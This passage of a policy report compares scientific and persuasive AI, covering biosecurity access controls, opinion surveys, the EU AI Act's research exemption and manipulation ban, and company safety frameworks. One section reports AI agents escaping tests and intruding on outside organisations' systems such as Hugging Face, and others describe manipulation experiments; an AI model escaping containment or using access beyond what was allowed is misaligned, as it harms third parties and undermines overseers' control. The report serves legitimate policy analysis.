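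Google DeepMind already restricts access to AlphaFold 3 in a similar way. Anyone can use a version of it online, but only academics and other non-commercial users can download the model. The company also had commercial reasons for this, so the arrangement shows that managed access is practical but not how much it reduces risk.

Many scientists object that managed access makes research less open. Other researchers need a model's code, data and internal settings to check a published result or build on it, and many journals and funders require authors to share them. Carter and Butchello reply that checking and improving a model should count as legitimate reasons for access. They also argue that an API can open a model to more people, because many scientists lack the computers or expertise to run a downloaded copy. Both points are reasonable, but under managed access researchers still lose the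 freedom to examine a model without asking permission.

Some of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed worried about who would count as legitimate. Informal checks tend to favour researchers at rich, established institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, particularly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear losing funding or being intimidated over their research interests. Foreign researchers might not trust a platform run by the US government.

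The burden on small developers may be the most serious practical problem. A university laboratory would have to pay for hosting and legal advice, and keep checking users after the student who built the model had left. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide cheap hosting and shared platforms. Without that help, a small developer would be tempted to either release the model to everyone or withhold it.

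Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose in *Know Your Scientist* that universities and other research institutions do most of the user checks, much as banks have to verify their customers. An institution would vouch for its researchers and could lose access if it repeatedly vouched for people who misused a model. They think this is more realistic than judging each protein design, because current software can't reliably tell whether an unfamiliar protein is dangerous. They consider the extra work small, since most designs are useless without a laboratory, and laboratories already have approval procedures.

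This would relieve small developers, but independent scientists would need an institution willing to sponsor them. It also assumes institutions would judge their own staff strictly, but Bloomfield and colleagues criticise American research oversight for relying too much on self-regulation.

Evo 2's developers have already released the model and its code openly, so it is too late for managed access. Managed-access rules could cover only models that are not yet public. They would matter most for models trained on new data about dangerous pathogens. These models are likely to be far less common than ordinary biological models.

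### Comparing the two kinds of harm

Persuasion can do harm on a very large scale because it needs only willing readers and a cheap model. Much of the harm is reversible, since the effects measured in experiments mostly faded within months and a second conversation could correct a false belief. But people can act on a false belief before they abandon it. A parent might refuse the measles vaccine because of what a chatbot said and regret it a year later, after the child has caught measles.

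Biological misuse is much rarer, because it takes skill, equipment and materials as well as information. Teran reports that experiments on whether language models help beginners with laboratory work have had mixed results, and that the gap between designing something on a computer and making it is still a major constraint. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, sees easier access to expert knowledge through AI as the most immediate risk, and AI-assisted pathogen design as a longer-term danger with the worst possible consequences. Those consequences would be hard to undo, because a software company can send out a security update within days, but a new vaccine takes months at best, and an infectious disease keeps spreading in the meantime.

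One way to rank the two harms is to multiply the likelihood of each by its severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI persuasion causes 1,000 deaths a year by turning people against medical treatment, and that a biological attack made possible by AI would kill 10 million. The ranking then depends on the chance of an attack.

| Chance of such an attack in a given year | Expected deaths per year | Compared with persuasion |
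|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | Ten times as many |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | The same |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | A tenth as many |

Nobody can say with confidence which row is closest to the truth, because there have been too few biological attacks of any kind to estimate the chance from experience. The relevant figure is also only the increase in that chance due to AI.

Even people who agreed on the middle row could rank the harms differently. Some would put biological misuse first because a society can survive a thousand extra deaths every year but might not recover from ten million at once. Others would put persuasion first because it is already happening, and because people could justify almost any restriction by imagining a vivid enough disaster. Counting deaths also leaves out much of what people dislike about manipulation, such as being deceived or losing trust in what they read.

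It seems reasonable to give irreversible catastrophes extra weight, but not unlimited weight. Strict controls also harm people if they delay treatments for the drug-resistant infections that kill 35,000 Americans a year. Several experts told Teran that their field has produced many tests of dangerous abilities without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. Until someone sets that level, a government can learn from a test that a model has become better at designing viruses and still not know whether to restrict it.

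## Surveys of what the public and scientists want AI used for

Americans are much more willing to let AI forecast the weather or develop medicines than to let it advise people about religion or help write a politician's speech. They object most to AI in matters they consider personal or political, whether or not it persuades anyone, so this divide resembles the one between scientific and persuasive AI but is not the same.

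### Which uses Americans accept

The most detailed evidence comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports how big a role respondents thought AI should play in ten areas. The table shows the percentage who gave each answer for eight of them. Most of the remaining respondents were not sure.

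| | Big role | Small role | No role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 35 | 39 | 12 |
| Developing new medicines | 31 | 35 | 18 |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23 | 38 | 22 |
| Providing mental health support | 11 | 34 | 36 |
| Choosing who serves on a jury | 5 | 28 | 47 |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 4 | 23 | 60 |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 3 | 16 | 66 |
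| Advising people about their faith in God | 3 | 8 | 73 |

Seventy-four per cent would give AI at least a small role in weather forecasting, and sixty-six per cent in developing medicines. But even for these uses, only about a third wanted AI to have a big role.

Pew's list doesn't divide neatly into science and persuasion. Most people accept using AI to identify suspects, which is neither. Two-thirds reject using it to judge whether two people could fall in love, although that is a prediction and technically closer to a weather forecast than to propaganda. Advice about faith comes closest to persuasion, but Pew didn't ask about political adverts or chatbots that campaign.

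Pew's wording probably exaggerates the gap. "Developing new medicines" names a benefit almost everyone wants, while "advising people about their faith in God" sounds like an intrusion. If Pew had asked about "designing new chemicals" and "answering questions about the Bible", the answers might have been closer together. Pollsters could test this by giving each wording to a random half of the sample.

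Support for the scientific uses also varies widely with education. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 85 per cent would give AI a role in developing medicines, compared with 52 per cent of those with no education beyond high school. Most people at every level of education think AI should have no role in matchmaking.

Another set of questions from the same survey avoids part of the wording problem. Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* describes seven situations in which people find out afterwards that AI was involved. In one, 71 per cent would like a candidate less if they learned that the candidate had used AI to help write a speech they liked. In another, 45 per cent would feel worse about a doctor's promising treatment if they learned that AI had recommended it, and 13 per cent would feel better, the largest positive share in any of the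 seven situations. Respondents begin by approving of both the speech and the treatment, so one-sided wording is a less likely explanation for the difference. These answers are therefore better evidence than the list of roles for the view that Americans mind AI more in politics than in medicine.

Support for AI in medical research doesn't always extend to a person's own care. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, in which 60 per cent were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment and 30 per cent were comfortable. It is consistent to welcome a drug that AI helped to design and still want a human doctor to prescribe it.

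### How many people name misinformation

Few people bring up misinformation without prompting. In the 2025 survey, 57 per cent of adults rated the risks of AI to society as high, and Pew asked them to give their main reason in their own words. Of these people, 18 per cent mentioned the effect on accurate information, for example that it is getting harder to tell what is real. As a share of all adults, that is:

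0.57 × 0.18 ≈ 0.10, or about one in ten

A larger group, 27 per cent of those who saw high risks, said AI would weaken human skills and relationships, for instance by making people lazy. Another 17 per cent worried about whether people could control AI.

Science was even less prominent among the benefits. A quarter of adults rated the benefits of AI as high, and 23 per cent of them, or about 6 per cent of all adults, mentioned expanding human and technological abilities, a category that includes faster scientific and medical progress. Neither science nor persuasion seems to be most people's main reason for liking or disliking AI.

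Far more people cite misinformation as a concern when a pollster suggests it. Santa Cruz Works' *AI’s Promise and Peril* reports that 68 per cent of the British public agreed that AI makes misinformation worse. Kennedy and colleagues found that 76 per cent of Americans considered it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, but 53 per cent had little or no confidence that they could.

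### General attitudes in the US and elsewhere

Americans are fairly pessimistic about AI as a whole. In a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, published that June, Pew Research Center found that 16 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, 40 per cent expected a negative effect, and 31 per cent expected equal amounts of both. People were less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives, with 23 per cent expecting it to be positive and 31 per cent negative.

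Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to make people view it more favourably. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than older people, but 48 per cent of them expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37 per cent of people aged 50 and over. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that concern among young adults is still rising and that they worry about losing jobs to AI.

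Attitudes to AI vary widely between countries. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. The share of Australians who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 45 per cent in 2024 to 34 per cent in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). Both pollsters asked about AI in general, so we can't tell whether South Koreans are more relaxed about political chatbots or are mainly thinking of factories and hospitals.

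### Penalties for AI and for persuasion

Someone who dislikes a campaign chatbot may object to the machine, to the attempt to change their mind, or to both. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) separated these objections in an experiment conducted in February and March 2026 with 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom.

Participants named a political or social issue that mattered to them. They then read one of four randomly assigned descriptions of a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to have a conversation. The descriptions differed in whether the conversation would be with a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and in whether its purpose was to inform people or to persuade them. Participants rated the idea on scales from 1 to 7 without having the conversation.

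The table gives each feature's effect in points on those scales. The persuasion columns compare persuading with informing, and the AI columns compare a chatbot with a human.

| | Persuasion, US | Persuasion, UK | AI, US | AI, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to the person's freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
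| Wish to avoid future campaigns | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | No clear effect | −0.23 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

People found persuasion less acceptable than informing even when a human did it, and found AI less acceptable than a human even when it only offered information. In the US, a chatbot that set out to persuade scored 1.08 points lower on acceptability than a human who set out to inform, the sum of the two effects (0.50 + 0.58). Persuasive intent mattered most for whether people felt their freedom was threatened, while the use of AI did more damage to the organisation's reputation.

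Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected the two penalties to reinforce each other, because a machine that tries to change someone's mind might seem especially sinister. They found no sign of this in either country. In the UK, the combined penalty was often smaller than the sum of the two. Persuasive intent lowered British participants' willingness to talk to a human by about 0.43 points, but hardly changed their willingness to talk to a chatbot.

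Participants disapproved of the chatbot but were no less willing to talk to it than to a human (last row of the table). British participants who usually avoid political conversations even responded relatively well to it, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine is less awkward. A campaign that used chatbots might therefore lose some goodwill without losing much of its audience. But the participants were paid to take a survey and only imagined the conversation, and real voters might ignore the message.

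The descriptions also disclosed the use of AI and the intent to persuade. A campaign that hid both would avoid the penalties unless it was caught, so unenforced disclosure rules could put honest campaigns at a disadvantage.

### AI experts

AI researchers are more optimistic about AI than the public, but they worry about misinformation at least as much. In a global survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks in AI, compared with 13 per cent of the British public, according to Santa Cruz Works. Yet 77 per cent of the researchers were concerned about misinformation, compared with 68 per cent of the public. The researchers apparently expected the benefits to outweigh this harm. Tech Brew (2025) lists the benefits they most often expected as better access to education (75 per cent), easier jobs (72 per cent) and better access to healthcare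 (57 per cent).

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, most of them European, in 2025. Of the public, 83 per cent thought AI's current effect on society was negative, compared with 46 per cent of practitioners. But the two groups largely agreed on which areas were going well or badly. Research and healthcare were among the areas rated most positively, and information integrity, meaning whether people can trust what they read and see, was rated most negatively.

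This is closer than Pew's list to the popular contrast between science and misinformation, but the sample was small and far from representative. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media and a website where people fill in one another's surveys. In the public group, 30 per cent worked in technology. More than half of that group also saw no net benefit from AI in any area, including research.

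*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. This is consistent with optimism about AI's benefits, since a researcher could hope for better medicines and still want companies to build powerful general-purpose models more slowly.

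### Scientists in other fields

In an older survey, scientists outside AI seemed mostly worried about the technology. CSTEPS, a research centre at Arizona State University, surveyed 232 science and engineering academics in the US in 2023. According to Schneier on Security, those who were more concerned than excited about generative AI in daily life outnumbered the more excited by nearly three to one. CSTEPS reports that 78 per cent named misinformation as a top concern when using AI tools, although 84 per cent of those who already used AI planned to continue. These academics were judging much weaker models than today's, so their answers are poor evidence of what scientists think now.

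The newest figures are far more positive, but they come from scientists keen enough on AI to have signed up for OpenAI's plan for academic researchers. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, a study run by OpenAI, report that 98 per cent of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The sample was only 251 people, according to a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. About 45 per cent said that the time they spent checking or correcting AI's answers limited its value. The news report also quotes Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, who fears that scientists who get their ideas from AI will crowd into the same popular subjects.

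For *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), Google surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and having a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The researchers combined the survey with records of Gemini use and a list of more than 2,600 specialised models. They concluded that language models, which help with analysis, code and manuscripts, complement specialised models, which supply predictions and data. If so, many scientists would want to use both.

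Scientists also distinguish between uses within their own work. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (Angelini and Lyrvall, 2026) analysed answers from 3,785 PhD students in science, engineering and medicine who chose to take part in a survey by the journal Nature. The students' comfort with AI depended on whether the task was, for example, writing an article, designing an experiment or summarising other people's papers, so they didn't divide simply into supporters and opponents.

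### From opinions to laws

People can reject a use of AI without wanting a law against it. Someone who thinks AI should play no role in matchmaking may just not want to use it that way themselves. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, which might suggest support for regulation, but 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024.

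Many respondents may also not realise that one model can do both the work they welcome and the work they reject. In its questionnaire, Pew Research Center (2025) told people only that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten people named chatbots when asked which technology first came to mind. None of the answers given by at least 3 per cent of people was a scientific or medical use.

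A person who wants AI to develop medicines but not to write speeches may therefore be imagining two separate systems. AlphaFold and a campaign chatbot are separate, but a general-purpose model can do both tasks. None of these pollsters asked whether people would accept a chatbot that helps researchers find drugs if it could also write political messages.

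## European law: the research exemption, general-purpose models and manipulation

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems by their purpose, their capabilities and the way people use them. It exempts AI that exists only for scientific research, places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and bans certain uses, including harmful manipulation. These approaches don't fit together well. The developer of a protein model that worries biosecurity experts may have almost no duties under any of them, while the company behind a chatbot that helps a chemist write up results has many.

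### Which rules apply now

The Act takes effect in stages, and in July 2026 the EU moved some of the dates with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). Its preamble explains that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and seven other practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
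| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI, and disclosing deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market, otherwise unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |
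| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and elections | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Most of the rules on persuasion therefore already apply. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for marking the output of older systems, and that short delay has also ended. The important exception is AI intended to influence how people vote, which the Act classes as high-risk. Developers of such AI now have until December 2027 to comply with the high-risk duties.

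### The research exemption

Article 2(6) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption applies to the system, not its user. Recital 25, an explanatory paragraph available on AI Act Explorer, confirms that any other AI stays under the Act even when researchers use it for research. A chemist might use ChatGPT only for chemistry, but OpenAI built it for general use, so OpenAI's duties under the Act don't change.

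Article 2(8) exempts a company's research, development and testing of an AI system from the Act until the company places the system on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gives the main training run and later fine-tuning as examples of exempt work. Commercial developers can rely on this clause, but it doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

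The exemption is less clear when scientists publish a model. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, point out that Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market. A laboratory that uses its own model or gives it directly to a collaborator is probably exempt, but one that uploads the model to a public site may not be, because a free download can count as placing it on the market. According to Freshfields, the European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include public repositories.

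The supply must still be part of a commercial activity, and a university could argue that sharing a model alongside a paper isn't commercial. Wernick and Meding think the law leaves this too uncertain, especially as leading AI conferences encourage authors to publish their models. The consequences are limited in practice, since most research models don't belong to any category the Act regulates. But a university that published a general-purpose model could have to do much the same paperwork as Google.

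Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, add that the exemptions depend on a division between commercial and non-commercial research that is outdated because universities and companies often build AI together. They want detailed guidelines and clear safe harbours. But a looser exemption would have problems too. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes hypothetical ways for a medical AI developer to stay in the "research" phase, such as deploying a system offshore or splitting a model across several systems.

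### When a company's test goes wrong

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude had also got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Google later reported something similar about Gemini. Article 2(8) appears to protect the companies' testing of models, but the victims were real organisations.

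The European Commission, the EU's executive, takes a broad view of its powers. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission holds that developers of the most advanced models must manage serious risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. In October the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models can't escape, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

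Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) drew attention to the legal problem. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces remarks by Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that a company has put an escaped agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, where Hugging Face has customers.

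The official's position is sensible as policy but hard to find in the Act's wording. Companies place products on the market deliberately, and nobody at OpenAI decided to supply Hugging Face with the system that intruded on it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation". He compared it with EU product liability rules, which let a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He thought that for AI, regulators might need to ask what the company had done to prevent the escape.

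The Commission could instead argue that a company failed to assess its risks properly before anything escaped. People familiar with the case described this possibility to Bloomberg, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The argument would work even if an escape doesn't count as a product launch, provided that the duty to assess risks begins before launch. Soares also reports that the Commission has acknowledged that a report from OpenAI about a separate escape in May is missing, which suggests that the Commission already considers some testing incidents reportable.

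Some of these models may never go on sale. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. According to Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, the Act generally doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally, unless the model is essential to a product or service or affects people's rights.

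Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues for wider coverage. On this reading, Article 2(8) exempts work done before employees start using a system. After that, the Act applies unless the system's only purpose is scientific research. The internal Claude model that settled the invariant subspace problem would be a hard case. Proving theorems is science, but Anthropic would lose the exemption if it had also built the model to write code for its products.

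Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or January 2027 and could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. If either company appeals against a fine, judges may decide how far the research exemption goes. Until they do, companies doing the most powerful internal research can't be sure which of it the Act covers.

### Why a protein model may not count

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission's guidelines give a rougher test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (calculations such as multiplying two numbers) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of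 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission first proposed 10^22 and admits training computation is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A model poses systemic risk if it is capable enough to threaten public health, safety or society on a large scale, and the Act presumes this when training the model took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from cyberattack, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

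Training ESM3, a protein-design model, took about 10^24 operations, ten times the lower threshold. But ESM3 generates proteins, not text or images. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate the model at present. The guidelines give models of weather patterns or physical systems as examples of what falls outside the general-purpose category.

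*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) offers two ways to bring such models under the Act without changing it. The Commission could declare that protein and DNA sequences are a kind of language. It could also use a clause in its guidelines that covers models that fail the usual test but are exceptionally general, since ESM3 handles several distinct tasks within biology. The argument about language seems weak, because the guidelines explain that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and their examples concern human speech and writing.

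The second route is more convincing. One of the Act's recitals treats a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and large-scale training as signs of generality, and even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Annex XIII, which lists criteria for identifying systemic risk, mentions biological sequences. Lawmakers would hardly have included these sequences if they had meant to exclude every model that works with them.

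Qureshi and colleagues also make a safety argument. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. An attacker has to complete every step, so making several easier can raise the chance of success even if none becomes easy. They based these judgements on documents about the model rather than on experiments. They also acknowledge work by Aidan Peppin and others, who argue that today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk and that good models of the risk are scarce.

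The other objection is that regulation would slow useful biology. Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strict duties and that academic work would remain exempt. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker because Wernick and Meding's reading suggests that an academic laboratory might lose its exemption by publishing its model.

Computation also turns out to be a poor guide to which version of ESM3 needs attention. Qureshi and colleagues attach the figure of 10^24 to the smallest version, which anyone can download, while Hopkins attaches it to the largest, which has 98 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb, which multiplies six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (units of training data), supports Hopkins. For the small version and one pass through 771 billion tokens, it gives:

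6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10^21

The small ESM3 model would need about fifteen passes through its training data to reach 10^23 operations. If the Commission dropped the language requirement but kept the computation threshold, the rule would cover the large ESM3, which customers can only use through an API with safety filters, but probably not the small one, which anybody can copy. It would also cover Evo 2, a much larger open model. Its developers trained the biggest version, which has 40 billion parameters, on 9 trillion base pairs, using about 2 × 10^24 operations.

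Even then, Evo 2's developers would have few obligations. The Act exempts open models from much of the ordinary documentation, and the copyright policy it still requires would not reduce the risk from viruses. To require a biological risk assessment, the Commission would have to classify a model as general-purpose and then designate it as having systemic risk, even though it falls below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Qureshi and colleagues think this is the quickest remedy, ideally combined with new guidelines.

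They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This would be slower, but it would fix the underlying problem. The Commission reasonably explains why language makes a model general, but a narrow model can also be dangerous. Another of their proposals is to add biological models to the EU's export-control list for dual-use goods. That could restrict sales abroad but wouldn't affect someone who misused a model inside the EU.

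### The ban on manipulation

Harmful manipulation comes first among the nine prohibited practices on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ban in Article 5 is narrower than its name suggests, because all of these conditions have to be met:

- The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision.
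- Somebody takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

A chatbot that guilt-trips a hesitant parent into booking the measles vaccine may be manipulating them, but if the vaccine is suitable for the child, it is hard to identify any significant harm. Significant harm would be much easier to show if the chatbot used the same tactic to talk the parent out of vaccinating. A separate ban on AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation also has a significant-harm condition.

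Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments show why that last condition matters. Gemini persuaded people to move imaginary money between two invented funds, so participants lost very little even in its most manipulative conversations. A bank's chatbot that used the same tactics to persuade a customer to move their pension into a risky fund could plausibly break the law.

The ban fits elections less well. A chatbot that deceives a voter about a candidate may change their vote, but it is difficult to show that one changed vote caused anybody significant harm. Harm would be easier to prove if the chatbot gave people the wrong voting date and they missed their chance to vote. The ban also, rightly, does not cover campaigns that persuade people with accurate facts, although the UK experiments suggest that models instructed to use facts are often the most persuasive.

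The harm condition is well justified because a ban on all manipulation could cover guilt-tripping charity appeals and much ordinary advertising. But it means regulators will usually need to know what happened after the conversation. The new ban on sexual images is easier to apply because the forbidden output is visible. Developers break that ban if they intend their system to make such images, or if it foreseeably and repeatedly does so without adequate safeguards. A similar rule for manipulation would require a reliable way to recognise it, but DeepMind's automated judge did little better than chance at matching ordinary people's ratings of the harder cases.

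### Labels and the Code of Practice

Article 50 covers transparency rather than harm. Chatbot developers must ensure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Developers of generative AI must mark its output so that software can detect it. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. The same duty applies to anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Commission has issued guidelines and a voluntary code covers marking.

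These rules are meant to reduce deception and manipulation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. They should help against fake people and fake recordings, but they don't require anyone to disclose that a chatbot is trying to change the user's mind. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey, people felt their freedom was threatened far more by persuasive intent than by the use of AI, so Article 50 doesn't require disclosure of what bothered them more. A campaign can also avoid the visible label on AI-written text by having staff review each article.

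The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further for the largest models. Companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they are meeting their duties under the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must always examine, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation here means persuasion, deception or personal targeting that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

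Under the Code, a company must test how much of this risk its model creates, decide in advance how much is acceptable, and add safeguards if the risk exceeds that level. Because this duty depends on what the model can do and applies before anyone has been harmed, it covers mass political persuasion that would be hard to prosecute under Article 5.

But it covers only models with systemic risk, which would leave out small models like the Llama that researchers made highly persuasive in the large UK study. Meta trained its eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the same rule of thumb gives roughly 7 × 10^23 operations. That is less than a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold, so a small persuasion model can fall below it much as a small protein model can. A consultant who trained such a model a little further wouldn't count as a general-purpose developer either, because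 the Commission's guidelines set the threshold for that at about a third of the original computation.

### Four systems compared

The table shows how the rules apply to four systems. The third row is for a university that is in the EU and trained the persuasion model itself.

| System | Research exemption? | Duties based on capability | Rules based on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model that a company sells to laboratories | No | Probably none | Little practical effect |
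| Chatbot that a chemist uses for research | No | Documentation, plus risk assessment if the model has systemic risk | Manipulation ban and Article 50 |
| Persuasion model built only for a university experiment | Yes | None | None under the Act |
| The same persuasion model, sold to a campaign | No | Probably none for the seller | Manipulation ban and Article 50, plus high-risk duties from December 2027 |

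A company that sells a protein model has placed it on the market, so it can't rely on the research exemption. The company still avoids the duties on general-purpose models if the Commission keeps to its language test. Article 5's ban on manipulation applies in principle, but a model that outputs amino acid sequences can't manipulate anyone. If a university built the same model and kept it in the laboratory, Article 2(6) would exempt it altogether.

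When a chemist uses a chatbot, nearly all the legal duties fall on the company that supplies it. The chemist doesn't have to write a risk assessment, but may notice the effects of one when the chatbot refuses a question about toxic compounds. The company would owe the same duties even if all its customers were scientists, unless it had built the model solely for research.

If psychologists train a model to change people's minds, test it on volunteers and then delete it, the research exemption removes the system from the whole AI Act, including the manipulation ban and the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The psychologists still have to obey data protection law and their university's ethics rules. Ethics rules can be weak protection, as in the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit, where the ethics committee's advice wasn't binding. Psychologists who instead gave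 instructions to a commercial chatbot, as in many published experiments, would have a much weaker claim to the exemption, because the chatbot's developer built it for general use.

The research exemption ends when the university sells its persuasion model to the campaign, even though the model itself is unchanged. The system must then identify itself as an AI, and its persuasion must comply with Article 5. Because the buyer intends to influence votes, the system will also count as high-risk and require risk management, documentation and human oversight. Those duties start only in December 2027, so a campaign could use the model in earlier elections without meeting them.

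In the two persuasion rows, the Act works roughly as intended, apart from the delay. It leaves an experiment to the university and regulates the same system once somebody uses it on voters. The first two rows are harder to defend, because the chatbot's developer must assess biological risks if the model is large enough, while the developer of a protein model that could do more to improve a pathogen may have no such duty.

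The chatbot's duties aren't necessarily excessive, since the chemist is only one of its many users. The gap is in the rules for specialised scientific models, and lawmakers could close it by requiring a risk assessment for any model with dangerous capabilities, whatever kind of output it produces. They would also need to settle whether publishing a model ends the research exemption. Otherwise, a university biologist who shares a protein model with other scientists could face duties meant for a large company, and could avoid them only by keeping the model secret.

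## Company safety rules and United States law

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so most limits on general-purpose models there come from the companies that make them. Leading companies publish safety frameworks that set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all restrict help with biological weapons, but they have found it much harder to decide what to do about persuasion.

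### OpenAI removes persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a model at the highest risk level could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI promised not to release a model it rated above "medium" in any category, so it would have had to withhold a sufficiently persuasive one.

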